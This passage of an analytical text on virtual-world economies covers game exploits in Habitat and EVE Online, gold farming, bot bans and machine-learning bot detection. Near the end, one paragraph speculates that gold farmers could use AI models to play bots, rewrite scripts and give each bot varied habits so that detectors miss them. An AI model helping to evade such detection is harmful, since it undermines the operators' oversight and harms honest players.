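Suppose the average knife is worth $300, a Covert item costs $10 and the seller's fee is 15 percent, as on Valve's marketplace. A player who buys five Covert items for $50, exchanges them for a knife and sells it receives $255 after the fee. Others will copy the trade, which pushes up the price of Covert items and adds knives to the market. If knives fall by a third to $200, the trade is no longer profitable once Covert items reach $34, more than triple their original price.

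Prices moved in those directions within hours. Cheap Covert items rose to several times their former price, and many knives and gloves lost much of their value. Market trackers had valued all the game's skins at about $6 billion before the update, and widely reported estimates of the loss over the next day or so were close to $2 billion.

The $2 billion loss was in estimated market value rather than cash. Trackers calculate this value by multiplying recent prices by the number of items in existence, but most owners had neither bought at those prices nor tried to sell. Still, people who had bought knives as investments lost money if they sold. Owners of cheap Covert items gained, as did anyone who bought them in the first minutes, and people who only wanted a knife to use could get one for less.

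The cause is much easier to identify here than in the blackout. Valve had not announced the change in advance, prices had no other obvious reason to jump that evening, and the two groups of items moved in opposite directions, as expected under the new rule. Covert items from collections without knives or gloves could serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, because traders might sell them to buy the items that qualified.

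The first day's prices were a poor guide to where the market would settle. Each exchange destroys five Covert items and creates one knife or pair of gloves. The condition above limits how far apart their prices can stay, but it doesn't determine either price level. Those levels depend on how many owners are willing to trade five items they like for a random one they may not like.

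## Exploited reward formulas and production bugs

Valve intended Counter-Strike 2 players to exchange Covert items for knives. Other operators have created profitable exchanges by mistake, and the first to notice were often players who quietly used them. Outsiders know about these cases mainly from operators' investigations and players' accounts. Operators have reason to play down the damage and players to boast, so the most reliable details are those that both report or that a reader can recalculate.

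### Two wrong prices in Habitat

An early case comes from Habitat, a virtual world that Lucasfilm Games built in the 1980s for the Commodore 64 home computer. Each character started with 2,000 Tokens, the game's currency, and received 100 more each day the player logged in. Vending machines sold goods, and pawn machines bought them back, normally at a discount. The designers gave each vending machine its own prices to make shopping around worthwhile.

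Morningstar and Farmer (1990), in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, describe setting two of these prices too low. One machine sold dolls for 75 Tokens, and the pawn machines bought them for 100. Another machine across town sold crystal balls for 18,000, and the pawn machines bought them for 30,000. A few players spent hours one night buying dolls and carrying them to a pawn machine, until they could afford a crystal ball. Each crystal ball then earned them 12,000 Tokens, the same profit as 480 dolls.

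Habitat's money supply quintupled overnight. *Habitat Anecdotes* (Farmer, 1988) reports that at least three people ended up with between 100,000 and 500,000 Tokens each. The increase was so large partly because the game's economy was small. If three such fortunes made up all the new money, all players together had previously held between 75,000 and 375,000 Tokens, equal to the starting balances of roughly 40 to 190 characters.

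The operators saw the increase in their daily database report and suspected a bug. They wrote to the two richest players, who replied that they had got the money fairly and would not explain how. Farmer was furious that nobody had filed a bug report. The players revealed the method after much pleading, and the operators corrected the prices. The newly rich players spent their money on treasure hunts for everyone else, and the organiser of the scheme later won an election for sheriff by a landslide.

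### A reward tied to market prices

Habitat's players took advantage of prices that the operators had set. In EVE Online in 2012, a group of players changed the price themselves.

In EVE's faction warfare, players join one of four militias and fight an opposing one. They earn loyalty points and spend them, along with some ISK, on goods in their militia's store. They can sell these goods to other players, so a loyalty point has a market value in ISK.

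Under an earlier rule, described in CCP's *War is a full time job*, the points for destroying an enemy ship depended on its hull, its technology level and its pilot's rank. No trade could change these, but the reward barely reflected what the victim had lost. For the Inferno expansion, which launched on 22 May 2012, the operator CCP switched to market prices. CCP's *Factional Warfare overhaul* gives the new formula as

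$$L=\frac{S-I+F+T}{10{,}000},$$

where $S$ is the market value of the ship, $I$ the largest possible insurance payout, $F$ the value of its equipment and $T$ the value of its cargo. An Abaddon battleship worth 196 million ISK, with a maximum payout of 161 million and 46 million in equipment, was worth 8,100 points. The old rule had paid 500.

CCP had considered abuse. It subtracted the maximum insurance whether or not the victim was insured, "to avoid farming", and it gave no points for defending a site, so that players could not collect them in safe systems. Dividing by 10,000 also seemed to make destroying one's own goods pointless. If a point is worth 2,000 ISK, two friends in opposing militias who blow up 10,000 ISK of their own cargo receive one point and lose 8,000 ISK. Engadget's *EVE Evolved Extra* (2012) had also argued in March, when CCP was still considering the idea, that players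 could not exploit such a reward because they would have to destroy several times its value.

The argument assumes that the price the software records for the cargo is close to what the friends would pay to replace it. If the recorded price is more than five times that amount, they profit.

### Why the first fix failed

Aryth (2012) describes in *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* how five members of the player alliance Goonswarm found such goods. Aryth was one of the five, and the account is boastful, but its main figures can be checked.

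The group began by destroying its own freighters full of minerals to build up a stock of points. It then turned to hydromagnetic datacores, a research component with a recorded price of 317,000 ISK. Destroying one should have earned

$$\frac{317{,}000}{10{,}000}=31.7 \text{ points}.$$

But a bug in Inferno made the software award points for cargo that survived the explosion as well as for cargo that was destroyed. The players kept collecting the surviving datacores and blowing them up until none were left. If half survived each time, the software counted the average datacore 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times, which comes to 63.4 points, close to the 63.5 that Aryth gives.

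The militia's store sold the same datacore for 25 loyalty points and 25,000 ISK, half the normal price. The militia got this discount by holding and upgrading star systems. Players could pay for upgrades with loyalty points, so the group spent its points to get the discount, and did so again whenever the militia lost it. Other members of the militia thought their own fighting had earned the discount.

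On 31 May, nine days after the launch, CCP stopped paying for items that survived (CCP Navigator, 2012, *Patch notes for Inferno*). The table shows the effect on one datacore, with points valued at 2,000 ISK and the cost of ships and hauling excluded. The last row applies the discount CCP had set for the highest level of control, which was intended to reduce goods to a quarter of the normal price.

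| | Points earned | Store price | Points gained | Profit in ISK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the bug, half price | 63.4 | 25 points + 25,000 ISK | 38.4 | +51,800 |
| After the fix, half price | 31.7 | 25 points + 25,000 ISK | 6.7 | −11,600 |
| After the fix, quarter price | 31.7 | 12.5 points + 12,500 ISK | 19.2 | +25,900 |

Aryth confirms that the fix made the datacore scheme unprofitable at the discount the group had at the time. But CCP had corrected how many times the software counted an item without changing the recorded price, so on these figures a bigger discount would have made datacores profitable again. The group found a much more lucrative method.

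### Points for 81 ISK

CCP's *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains that the recorded price was a rolling average of what buyers had paid over a set number of days. The players guessed that the period was about 90 days and tested this on an implant (a character upgrade) that sold only five to ten times in 90 days across the whole game. They traded it among themselves for billions of ISK, and its recorded price rose to a record high at the next updates.

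An invented example shows why they needed an item that almost nobody bought. Suppose an item has $n$ genuine sales at price $p$, and the group adds $m$ sales to itself at price $q$. If the average gives every sale equal weight, it becomes

$$\frac{np+mq}{n+m}.$$

With 10 genuine sales at 100,000 ISK and 10 fake ones at 100 million, the average rises to about 50 million. Destroying one of these items then earns about 5,000 points, worth 10 million ISK. The fake sales cost the group little beyond trading fees, since it is paying itself. If the item had a million genuine sales, the same 10 fake ones would raise the average by only 1 percent. Using a median would not have helped here, because an eleventh fake sale would have raised it to 100 million ISK, although a median resists a few extreme prices better than an average does.

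The group picked an unpopular item from the militia store, inflated its recorded price and bought it in bulk. One account loaded the goods into a cheap hauler, and another in the opposing militia destroyed it. Aryth puts the cost at 81 ISK a point. Each point had a resale value of about 2,000 ISK, so each ISK spent returned almost 25. If the 81 ISK covers everything the group paid for the goods, the recorded price was more than 120 times what the group paid.

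This is a clear case of Goodhart's law. The older formula, based on hull and rank, was cruder, but players could not manipulate it by trading.

*Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points* (CCP Navigator, 2012) reports that CCP adjusted some of the recorded prices by hand on 21 June. CCP then changed the system to keep recorded prices closer to actual costs. A later update, described in EVE University's *Inferno 1.3*, replaced the store discount with a bonus on points earned. The discount had lowered the cost of each round of destruction by making goods cheaper, but the bonus did not affect store prices.

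### How much the players made

News reports put the profit at 5 trillion ISK, and Engadget valued that at $175,000, based on the price of game time. CCP had not verified the total. Its security administrator, Sean Conover, doubted in Prima Games' *CCP* that anyone had a real calculation, but said the players had generated loyalty points in the "low single-digit billions".

These two figures are at least compatible, since 2.5 billion points at 2,000 ISK each would come to 5 trillion ISK. But the group could not have sold that many at the old price. Aryth describes implant prices "going off a cliff" as the group sold thousands of them. Like the $2 billion loss in Counter-Strike 2, the 5 trillion is probably closer to a valuation than to money anyone could have collected.

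Habitat's alarm would not have caught this exploit, because the players created loyalty points rather than ISK. Selling store goods to other players added no ISK to the economy, and paying the store removed some. An operator watching only the money supply would have seen no suspicious increase, and perhaps even a slight fall. The count of loyalty points was much more informative, as CCP's chart of points earned in 2012 has an enormous spike lasting about two weeks.

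The spike would also mislead anyone who used the same chart to evaluate the new reward, which CCP introduced to encourage fighting between players. A before-and-after comparison of points earned would have made the reward look like a spectacular success, although much of the increase came from five people destroying their own haulers. One of the five also distorted the records of territory by upgrading, as a joke, all 13 of the opposing militia's systems to the maximum in a single morning.

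### Free goods from starbases

The militia reward worked as written, apart from the counting bug. An older exploit in EVE arose from a shortcut in the code. *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (CCP Lilith et al., 2009), CCP's report on that exploit, is unusually detailed.

Player corporations could build starbases that processed minerals mined from moons. In the simplest setup, one silo supplied a raw material to a reactor, and a second silo stored the finished product. Once an hour, the software checked that the reactor had its inputs, used them up and marked the reactor as having produced. The mark allowed the second silo to collect the product an hour later.

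The software worked through each chain from the beginning, starting with structures that received nothing from any other. To save processing time, the programmers made it skip any reactor in that position, assuming that a reactor without a supplier could never run. This assumption held only for reactors that had never had a supplier, and a player could start a reactor normally and then cut its supply links. The software then skipped the reactor without clearing its mark from the last successful hour, so the second silo kept collecting a full hour's product every hour from a reactor that used no materials.

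CCP fixed the bug by making the software check every reactor, with or without links. The company also searched its database for reactors that had no supplier but were still marked as producing, and found 232 at 178 starbases belonging to seven corporations. Of these, 150 made ferrogel or fermionic condensates, materials for advanced "Tech II" equipment and ships. Both required moon minerals that were among the rarest in the game, and corporations fought wars over the moons that held them.

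CCP estimated the proceeds at 6.7 trillion ISK by multiplying the amount each reactor could have made by the average price and subtracting running costs. Allowing for reactors that players had since shut down and for higher past prices, it estimated a range of 6 to 12 trillion. Three corporations had received 88 percent of the 6.7 trillion, or about 5.9 trillion. Two of the seven corporations sold their proceeds for real money.

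CCP concluded that the sum was only about 0.7 percent of the 964 trillion ISK that players had traded on the market in 2008. This understates the exploit's importance. The market total covers every product in the game and counts an item again each time somebody resells it, so the percentage is a poor measure of the effect on the few markets where the exploiters sold. In CCP's first public notice, *Update regarding the Starbase exploit*, Svarthol (2008) had called the market effects "considerable and far reaching".

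### How growing demand hid the free supply

Players had probably been able to use the bug since starbases arrived in November 2004, but until 2007 they used it only on a small scale, perhaps because running a starbase cost too much for the gain. Two changes then made it more profitable. In late 2006, CCP gave players a new way to produce Tech II designs, which increased demand for the materials, and an expansion in December 2007 raised demand and prices again. The largest operations started around mid-2008.

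By then, trade in both materials had been growing at a similar rate for almost three years, so another increase looked normal. Prices were a better clue, because higher demand normally raises both price and quantity traded, while extra supply raises quantity and lowers price. In the second half of 2008, quantities rose and prices fell. This did not prove cheating, because the high prices could have led honest producers to expand.

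The pattern became much clearer once CCP had identified the exploiters and could examine their trades. The ten biggest exploiters' ferrogel sales had grown more slowly than the market until June 2008, then rose sharply. The timing still doesn't match perfectly, because prices of both materials in the game's main trading hub began to fall around the start of April, about two months before the biggest operations. Smaller operations may have started the decline, or honest producers may have contributed.

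To see how far the effects had spread, CCP Lilith and colleagues compared Tech II goods that needed the affected materials with goods that did not. The Deimos, a warship that needed them, sold for around 85 million ISK in 2008, drifting down in the second half of the year. After the discovery in December, its price rose to about 95 million, close to where it had started the year. The price of the Zealot, another warship that needed them, began to rise at the same time. The Cruise Missile Launcher II, which did not need the materials, rose a little in December and soon fell back. CCP lists two more unaffected products whose prices did not follow the warships' pattern.

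This comparison works like an informal difference-in-differences. If an influx of players or a general burst of spending had raised prices, the missile launcher should have stayed expensive too, so the warships' prices very likely rose because of the materials. However, the comparison can't measure how much the free supply had depressed those prices. CCP chose a handful of products and compared their price charts by eye. Speculators also bought warships as soon as the news broke, before builders were paying more for materials, and fermionic condensates went on to a record high, so some of the increase reflected fear of a shortage. Alchemy, an alternative production method that players were still learning, should have lowered prices.

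### What to do with the players

CCP treated the two groups very differently. It destroyed every starbase using the bug and permanently banned players who had taken part directly. It closed 134 accounts in all, including those of people who had laundered the proceeds or benefited in other ways.

The five faction warfare players kept their accounts in good standing because they had reported the exploit themselves after about two weeks. CCP seized their points and store goods and planned to remove the gains and refund the ISK they had invested. It also gave the person who reported the exploit its usual reward for informants.

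With that leniency, a player who finds an exploit has little to lose by trying it, because the worst outcome is a return to the starting point. Even with a 90 percent chance of being caught, a scheme worth 1 trillion ISK has an expected gain of 100 billion. CCP seems to have recognised the problem, since it warned players to report exploits before using them. But harsh punishment gives people who have already used an exploit more reason to stay silent. The starbase corporations did keep their secret, but they were also making a fortune from it, so we can't tell from the two cases how much the expected penalty mattered.

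Punishment also affects players who had no part in the exploit. Chen, He and Yang (2023) studied this in *Platform Loophole Exploitation, Recovery Measures, and User Engagement*, using records from an online game. The records covered more than 92,000 active players and two incidents in which a bug let some players obtain valuable tools with minimal effort, according to *Punishment for online gamers who exploit bugs critical for ongoing game success* (Alsup, 2024). The operator punished the exploiters in the second incident but not the first.

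Players who had not used the bugs logged in less, played for less time and spent less after both incidents. The reductions were larger when the exploiters went unpunished, especially among the players most directly affected. Chen and colleagues conclude that the operator's poor response was the main cause, more than the bugs themselves.

The reaction is plausible, but comparing two incidents gives only weak evidence for it. They involved different bugs at different times, and the first may have annoyed players more. The players angriest about cheating may also have left after the first incident, in which case those who remained would have been more tolerant, and their activity would have fallen less after the second whatever the operator did. An operator can't easily randomise punishment, but it could compare many incidents, or compare players who learned of a punishment with similar players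 who did not.

### Exploits that leave no report

All these cases are public because somebody discovered them. Unnoticed exploits prompt no investigation and usually no boastful forum post, so the published cases are subject to survivorship bias.

The bias can be large. Suppose players find 100 exploits, of which 20 are big and 80 small, and operators discover 90 percent of the big ones but only 10 percent of the small ones. The public record will contain 18 big exploits and 8 small ones. A reader would conclude that about 70 percent of exploits are big, when the true share is 20 percent. Small exploits may also have a larger combined effect than the record suggests.

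The record is similarly misleading about how long exploits last. Habitat's operators noticed theirs the next morning, CCP heard about the loyalty points after two weeks, and the starbase bug lasted about four years. Any average of such figures leaves out the exploits that are still running. Players like to publish schemes that worked and rarely describe ones that failed, so nobody can use their accounts to estimate how often an attempt succeeds.

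An operator can miss a bug even after players report it. CCP learned about the starbase bug from a player's petition that had waited five days for an answer. Later that month, Svarthol wrote that the company had been unable to confirm any petition about it from 2004 to 2006. By February, CCP Lilith and colleagues had found two from October 2005, three years before the company learned of the bug, and another from October 2007. Staff had treated each as one player's technical problem. They closed one bug report because they could not reproduce the fault, and filed the 2007 petition as an exploit but never investigated it.

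CCP promised to monitor individual items automatically instead of relying on general market trends. This should catch sudden changes, like the spike in loyalty points, more easily than a slow increase that resembles ordinary growth. Checking the production rules directly could have caught the starbase bug much earlier, because a reactor that makes goods without using materials is wrong at any scale. CCP searched its database for such reactors, but only after it knew what to look for.

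An operator can also estimate how many exploits it is missing by searching in two independent ways. Suppose an audit of the code finds 20 exploits, players report 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Players reported half of the exploits that the audit found. If they reported half of all exploits, there are 30 in total, and the two searches together missed five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases, which seems likely for exploits.

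## Bots, ban waves and black markets

Operators can usually tell that bots are active in their games without being tipped off. Many of these bots earn currency for real-money trading, the sale of game money or goods for ordinary money, which usually breaks the operator's terms. A ban is therefore a cost to the business running the bots, and its effect depends on how that business works and what it earns.

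### How gold farmers work

Gold farmers collect currency and goods in a game, by bot or by hand, and sell them to other players. Zheng (2026), in *Pay-to-Win Power*, interviewed four people in the Chinese trade and described businesses of three sizes. Solo farmers do everything themselves. A small studio may be half a dozen people in an apartment who find customers by joining guilds on one server. Large companies rent offices, employ separate customer-service staff and buy much of their gold from solo farmers. The companies advertise through throwaway characters and accept that these will be banned.

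In *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018) traced the flow of goods in Lineage, a Korean fantasy game. Many farming accounts gather money and items and pass them to a few "bankers", which store the goods and sell them to customers, sometimes through a broker. On a map of trades, such a group looks like a star, with a banker in the middle linked to hundreds of farmers. Account thieves organise themselves similarly. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017) describes four stolen accounts that collected goods and a fifth that stored them and passed them on. Because farmers hand over their earnings regularly, an operator that bans a farmer recovers only the goods that account still holds.

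Lee and colleagues estimated Lineage's black market at about $60 million a year, equal to a quarter of the game's official sales in 2014. The average selling account took in about $209 a week. These are rough estimates, because the team inferred sales from trades between suspicious groups and ordinary players. Their weekly count of these trades correlated only at 0.47 with listings on two trading websites.

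One group of traders in Lineage had adapted to an automated rule. The game charged a duty to characters that used its shop system more than forty times a week, which limited anyone who made a living by buying low and selling high. The rule counted each character's transactions separately, so when one character reached the limit, the trader moved all its stock to another character, which carried on trading and returned the stock a week later.

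### When a bot is worth running

A bot pays for itself if its expected income before a ban exceeds the cost of a new account and of running the bot:

$$RT > A + CT.$$

Here $R$ is the bot's income per day, $C$ its running cost per day, $T$ the expected number of days before a ban and $A$ the cost of a replacement account, including any work needed to make it productive. In a hypothetical example, a bot earns $2 a day, costs $0.50 a day to run and lasts 30 days, and a new account costs $15, so the profit is $30 per account. The operator can remove this profit in three ways.

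| Situation | Income per day | Days before ban | Account cost | Profit per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 | 30 | $15 | $30 |
| Faster detection | $2 | 10 | $15 | $0 |
| Dearer accounts | $2 | 30 | $45 | $0 |
| Lower demand for gold | $1 | 30 | $15 | $0 |

But bans also make gold scarcer, which raises its price. If faster detection removes so many bots that the price doubles, a new bot earns $4 a day and makes a $20 profit in its ten days. Farmers will keep opening accounts until the profit disappears, which happens when

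$$R = C + \frac{A}{T}.$$

That is $1 a day when bots last 30 days and $2 when they last 10. In the long run, faster bans therefore work like a tax that doubles the black-market price. The number of bots that remain depends on how much less gold players buy at that price. Giving buyers a legal alternative avoids this drawback because it lowers the price.

Banning each bot as soon as it is detected shows its maker which behaviour gave it away. Banning bots in waves hides this, but lets them earn until the next wave. If waves come every 60 days, an account opened just after one makes $75 before the next.

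### Unholy Rage

In EVE Online, CCP first tried to reduce demand for black-market ISK, the in-game currency. In November 2008 it introduced PLEX, game time that one player can buy from CCP for real money and sell to another for ISK. On 22 June 2009, after a trial in March, it banned just over 6,200 paying accounts at once in an operation called Unholy Rage.

In *Unholy Rage*, GM Grimmi (2009) reported for CCP that the banned accounts were about 2 percent of active accounts, yet the processor load per user fell by 30 percent. The contrast is a little misleading, because bots stay online far longer than people. The Nosy Gamer (2012) found that the average number of accounts online fell by 13.8 percent in nine days, from 31,707 to 27,333. The banned accounts could explain the whole drop if each had been online for about 17 hours a day. In that case, each bot used around four times as much processing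 power while online as an ordinary player. Ten Ton Hammer's *EVE's Economics and Unholy Rage Video* (2009) gives a smaller saving of 15 percent per user, which would mean each bot used roughly twice as much.

After the ban, the price of one implant nearly doubled and sales fell. CCP had banned some accounts only temporarily, for research, and when these became active again, they sold the implants they had hoarded. The price dropped, and CCP banned the accounts permanently. This accidental reversal is better evidence than the original ban because a rival explanation would have to account for both the rise and the fall.

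Most of the market hardly reacted. The number of trades and their total value each fell by about 10 percent, and a summer lull may explain part of the drop. Ordinary players began mining the asteroids that bots had stripped.

### From one big wave to monthly bans

The bots returned despite the bans. CCP had banned more than 18,000 paying accounts by November 2009, according to Engadget's *EVE's Quarterly Economic Newsletter focuses on impact of anti-RMT operation* (2009), and The Nosy Gamer puts the operation's eventual total at over 30,000 bans, many of them for repeat offenders. GM Grimmi wrote in *Raging on* (December 2010) that CCP was banning hundreds of accounts a week and had "by no means stamped out" the trade. CCP's economist, Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, explained in CBS News' *EVE Online* that people keep trying as long as the financial incentive is there.

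CCP also punished buyers by confiscating the ISK they had bought, which can leave them with a negative balance. CCP Games' *Team Security RMT Update* covers three weeks in which the company reversed the purchases of 524 accounts. Only about ten customers cancelled their accounts over it, and many others switched to PLEX. Operators that punish buyers may therefore lose fewer customers than they might fear, though three weeks is a short period for counting cancellations.

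Black-market prices offer some evidence that bans work like a tax. The Nosy Gamer (2018) tracked the price of ISK on one trading site during a run of bans that spring and summer. The price rose 38.9 percent, from $4.32 to $6.00 per billion. The blogger thought enforcement had played a large part but noted that wars between alliances had also disrupted supply.

At such prices, a light penalty hardly matters. PC Gamer's *Bots are threatening EVE Online's economy and players are fed up* quotes a player's estimate that one bot ring could earn about 1.1 trillion ISK a month, worth about $4,750 at the lower price. CCP Games' *EVE Security Update* gives a three-day suspension as the general first penalty for paying accounts in 2020, which would cost that ring about $475. CCP permanently banned free accounts, which are much easier to replace, immediately.

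By 2026 farmers had also automated account replacement. CCP Games' *Monthly Ban Report* (2026) for June describes hundreds or thousands of accounts created within a very short time, apparently by software. CCP closes the vast majority before they can log in. Without these closures, every automatically created account could start earning, and $A$ would fall almost to zero.

The same report lists 3,165 bans for macro use (forbidden automation). CCP bans every account linked to an offender, so this figure is not a count of active bots. Ban totals also depend on how hard the operator looks for bots. Bans for botting surged in August 2019, during the blackout, then fell by about a third to 2,822 in September, according to EVE Online's report. The number of bots may have fallen by less, or not at all.

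### RuneScape limits trade, then frees it

Jagex, the British operator of the fantasy game RuneScape, tried to stop gold sellers from delivering what they sold. A seller who has been paid $20 through a website must give the buyer gold in the game without taking anything of similar value in return. In December 2007, Jagex announced in *Trade and Drop Changes* that players could gain or lose no more than 3,000 coins through unequal trades every 15 minutes. The limit applied immediately to most new accounts and to everyone else from January 2008.

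Jagex also restricted other ways for players to transfer wealth. If a player dropped an item worth 3,000 coins or more, other players could no longer see it. Jagex capped the stakes in duels and removed fights between players in the Wilderness, where the winner could take the loser's goods, according to Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011).

The limit of 3,000 coins every 15 minutes was low enough to ruin the coin-selling business. Jagex's chief executive told BBC News that the company had removed more than 525 billion farmed coins in 2007, worth over $2.6 million, or about $5 per million coins. Delivering a million coins under the limit would take 83 hours, so a seller would earn about 6 cents an hour, without counting the time spent farming the coins.

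A gift between players looks the same as a delivery of purchased goods. Discussing a similar proposal, the game designer Koster (2007) argued that an operator would have to remove every way for one player to help another. Jagex offered replacements, including a central market and a system for lending skills. It later raised the transfer limit for players who had completed more quests. According to Mod Mark's *Trade margin increase*, subscribers with 270 quest points could transfer 60,000 coins every 15 minutes, while accounts with fewer than ten points could transfer 5,000. Regular players got most of their freedom back, but sellers who wanted the higher limit had to risk accounts that had taken a lot of work to build.

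According to the Old School RuneScape Wiki, the 2007 changes drastically reduced both bots and gold sellers, while players' reactions were mixed. In a referendum that ended in January 2011, 91 percent voted to bring back free trade, according to the RuneScape Wiki, and Jagex lifted the limits on 1 February.

Jagex had expected more botting after the limit ended. By October, it admitted in its *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* that the problem was "still huge" and that the war was "not going in our favour". The limit very probably did suppress bots, because botting fell after it began and was a huge problem again after it ended. However, Jagex published no series of bot counts covering both changes, so nobody outside the company can estimate by how much.

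### Bot-nuking day

On 25 October 2011, Jagex released an update to RuneScape that disabled "reflection" bots, which read information from inside the running game program. Jagex estimated in *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All* that these made up 98 percent of the bots in the game. Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012) reports that bot makers had got round earlier countermeasures within hours. It also reports that Jagex banned 1.35 million free and 150,000 paying accounts in one day, that it lost $750,000 a month in subscriptions, and that activity on its servers fell by 60 percent.

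Activity fell even though Jagex ran four days of bonus rewards from the day of the update, which should have drawn in real players. The ban totals are less reliable. Jagex's announcement the week before had already mentioned 1.5 million recent bans, so later reports may have wrongly attached that figure to the day of the update. Guinness World Records' *Most bots banned in a week* gives 7.7 million for a week. PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day* reports that bot makers opened 100,000 to 200,000 accounts every day, so many of the banned accounts may have been disposable and no longer in use.

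Daniel Clough, a Jagex executive, said in Engadget's *Free for All* (2011) that after the update ordinary players faced less competition for resources and could again make money in ways that bots had spoiled. The update also caused lag, which Jagex spent the following weeks fixing.

In *Jagex vs. IBot & Anti-Bot Update*, Gerhard, the chief executive, acknowledged that bots reading the picture on the screen still worked, and Jagex eventually brought back part of the trade limit. In *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, he blamed disposable free accounts for most gold farming and stopped new ones from giving away more than 25,000 coins a day. Buying a subscription removed the limit permanently. The new limit was much narrower than the 2007 rule because it spared existing players and raised the cost of the accounts that farmers used up fastest.

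Jagex later competed for the buyers too by selling Bonds, $5 items that players could redeem for membership or trade in the game. The company said a crackdown that included Bonds had cut the wealth generated by gold farming by more than 80 percent, according to MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system*. Even so, Jagex's *Protecting Game Integrity* (2017) reported 237,923 bot bans in one month in Old School RuneScape, a separate version of the game. Sellers also delivered gold through staked duels. PC Invasion reports that 38 percent of Jagex's bans for real-money trading arose at the Duel Arena, which the company decided to remove.

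### Recognising a bot by its behaviour

Blocking one kind of program, as Jagex did in 2011, leaves the others running. Operators therefore also search their logs for accounts that act like bots, whatever software they use. *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) tested this approach on 88 days of records from Aion, a fantasy game run by the Korean company NCSOFT. Of the 49,739 characters that had played for more than three hours, NCSOFT had identified 7,702 as bots.

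Human players hardly ever harvested more than 1,000 items in a day, while 60 percent of bots harvested more than 5,000. Most human group sessions lasted less than 2 hours 20 minutes, while most bot sessions lasted more than 4 hours 10 minutes. Bots also interacted with a narrower range of players, trading and grouping mainly with a few other bots.

Kang and colleagues gave 62 such measures to a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and combines their answers. They trained it on nine-tenths of the characters, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every tenth had been tested. Its accuracy was 96.06 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for a program that called every character human.

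Precision and recall are more informative. Precision, the share of flagged characters that NCSOFT had labelled as bots, was 95.6 percent. Recall, the share of labelled bots that the program flagged, was 74.2 percent. Applying these rates to the whole population gives roughly the following numbers.

| | NCSOFT's label: bot | NCSOFT's label: human |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags it | 5,715 | 263 |
| Program does not flag it | 1,987 | 41,774 |

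The program thus missed about a quarter of the known bots. (The table implies an accuracy of 95.5 percent, so the published figures don't fit together exactly.)

Precision also depends on how common bots are. The program flagged about 0.63 percent of the characters labelled human. In a game with a million players of whom 1 percent are bots, the same error rates would flag 7,420 bots and about 6,200 people. If the operator banned everyone flagged, almost half the bans would be mistaken.

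### What the labels leave out

The labels came from NCSOFT's list of banned accounts, so the 96.06 percent accuracy measures agreement with past bans. A program would have lost accuracy by catching any careful bot that NCSOFT had missed, and gained accuracy by flagging any tireless human player NCSOFT had banned by mistake.

The program flagged some characters that NCSOFT hadn't identified as bots. Kang and colleagues suspected that these were bots the company hadn't banned yet, and they found some bots among them. But if researchers treat every such disagreement as a bot missing from NCSOFT's ban list, no result could show that the program had flagged an innocent player.

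Park, Park and Kim (2020), in *Understand Watchdogs*, used Aion data from the same months and explain that NCSOFT corrected bot labels when players successfully disputed them. Their version has 209 fewer players and 1,489 fewer bots than Kang and colleagues'. If the two versions otherwise cover the same characters, at least 1,280 went from "bot" to "human", about a sixth of the original bot labels. Differences in how the teams prepared the data may account for some of the difference, but it suggests that the original list was far from perfect.

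Trade networks provide a partly separate check. In Lineage, Lee and colleagues found that NCSOFT had banned 65.6 percent of the members of large star-shaped groups for using bots, compared with 10.05 percent in the main community of ordinary players. The team identified the groups without using ban data, so the gap is good evidence that the star-shaped groups were mostly farming operations. It is weaker evidence against any one member, since about a third of the members had not been banned.

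### Bots that adapt

Random splits of old data can't show how well a detector catches new bots, because accounts running the same script probably end up in both the training and the test set. A bot maker who learns that harvesting 5,000 items a day attracts attention can set the limit at 1,000. The detector is still useful, because cutting the harvest by 80 percent would reduce the invented bot's income from $2 a day to $0.40, less than it costs to run.

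Because accounts are cheap, farmers can make up for some of the loss by using more of them. Lee and colleagues found that members of Lineage's large star-shaped groups played for only short periods, apparently to avoid detection, yet earned more per hour than members of less organised groups.

Park, Lee and Kim (2019), in *Show Me Your Account*, proposed detecting bots by tracking characters' wealth, arguing that a bot can change how it moves or chats but must still accumulate goods and hand them over. Their program identified 98 percent of labelled bots in Aion, and 92 percent of the characters it flagged were labelled bots. They predicted that it would keep working as bots changed, but they tested it only on data from about a month in 2010.

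More recent systems try to work without labels. *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (2025) looks for groups of characters that move alike, because staff can't label new patterns as fast as they appear. In *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, Son and Kim (2025) grouped characters that took almost the same time to reach each level in three NCSOFT games. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, remove any that looked human, since wrongful bans can lead to legal disputes. This cut the list of suspects by 34 to 46 percent. The remaining accounts in each group had more similar login records, which suggests that the same people controlled them. Without independent labels, the researchers could not tell how many of the removed characters were human or how many bots the method had missed.

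Operators already use AI to detect cheating on a large scale. OECD's *AI System Targets Cheating in Honor of Kings, Bans 1.27 Million Accounts* (2026) describes a system in a Chinese battle game that checks for signs that someone other than the owner is playing an account to raise its rank, such as the timing of attacks. The system has led to penalties for more than 1.27 million accounts since 2025, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the penalties were mistakes.

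Much less public evidence exists about farmers who use AI models to play. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) reviewed earlier game-playing agents as possible testers and found that many adapted poorly or needed expensive data. Models have improved greatly since then, so cost is now probably the greater obstacle. The invented bot clears $1.50 a day, so a farmer who spent more than that on a model to choose its every action would lose money. Using a model only occasionally, to rewrite a script after a patch or to answer a suspicious player, would be far cheaper. A model could also give each bot slightly different habits, which would weaken any detector that looks for near-identical accounts. The bots would still have to pass their gold to an account that sells it, and the game would log those transfers.

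## Automated policing and cooperation among players

Many operators also use software to punish players for how they treat each other. This is harder than finding bots, because the same logged act can be an assault, an accident or part of a duel between friends. Ultima Online's designers tried a series of automated penalties for killing other players. Raph Koster, the lead designer, wrote about the problem at the time and for decades afterwards.

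### Ultima Online leaves policing to its players

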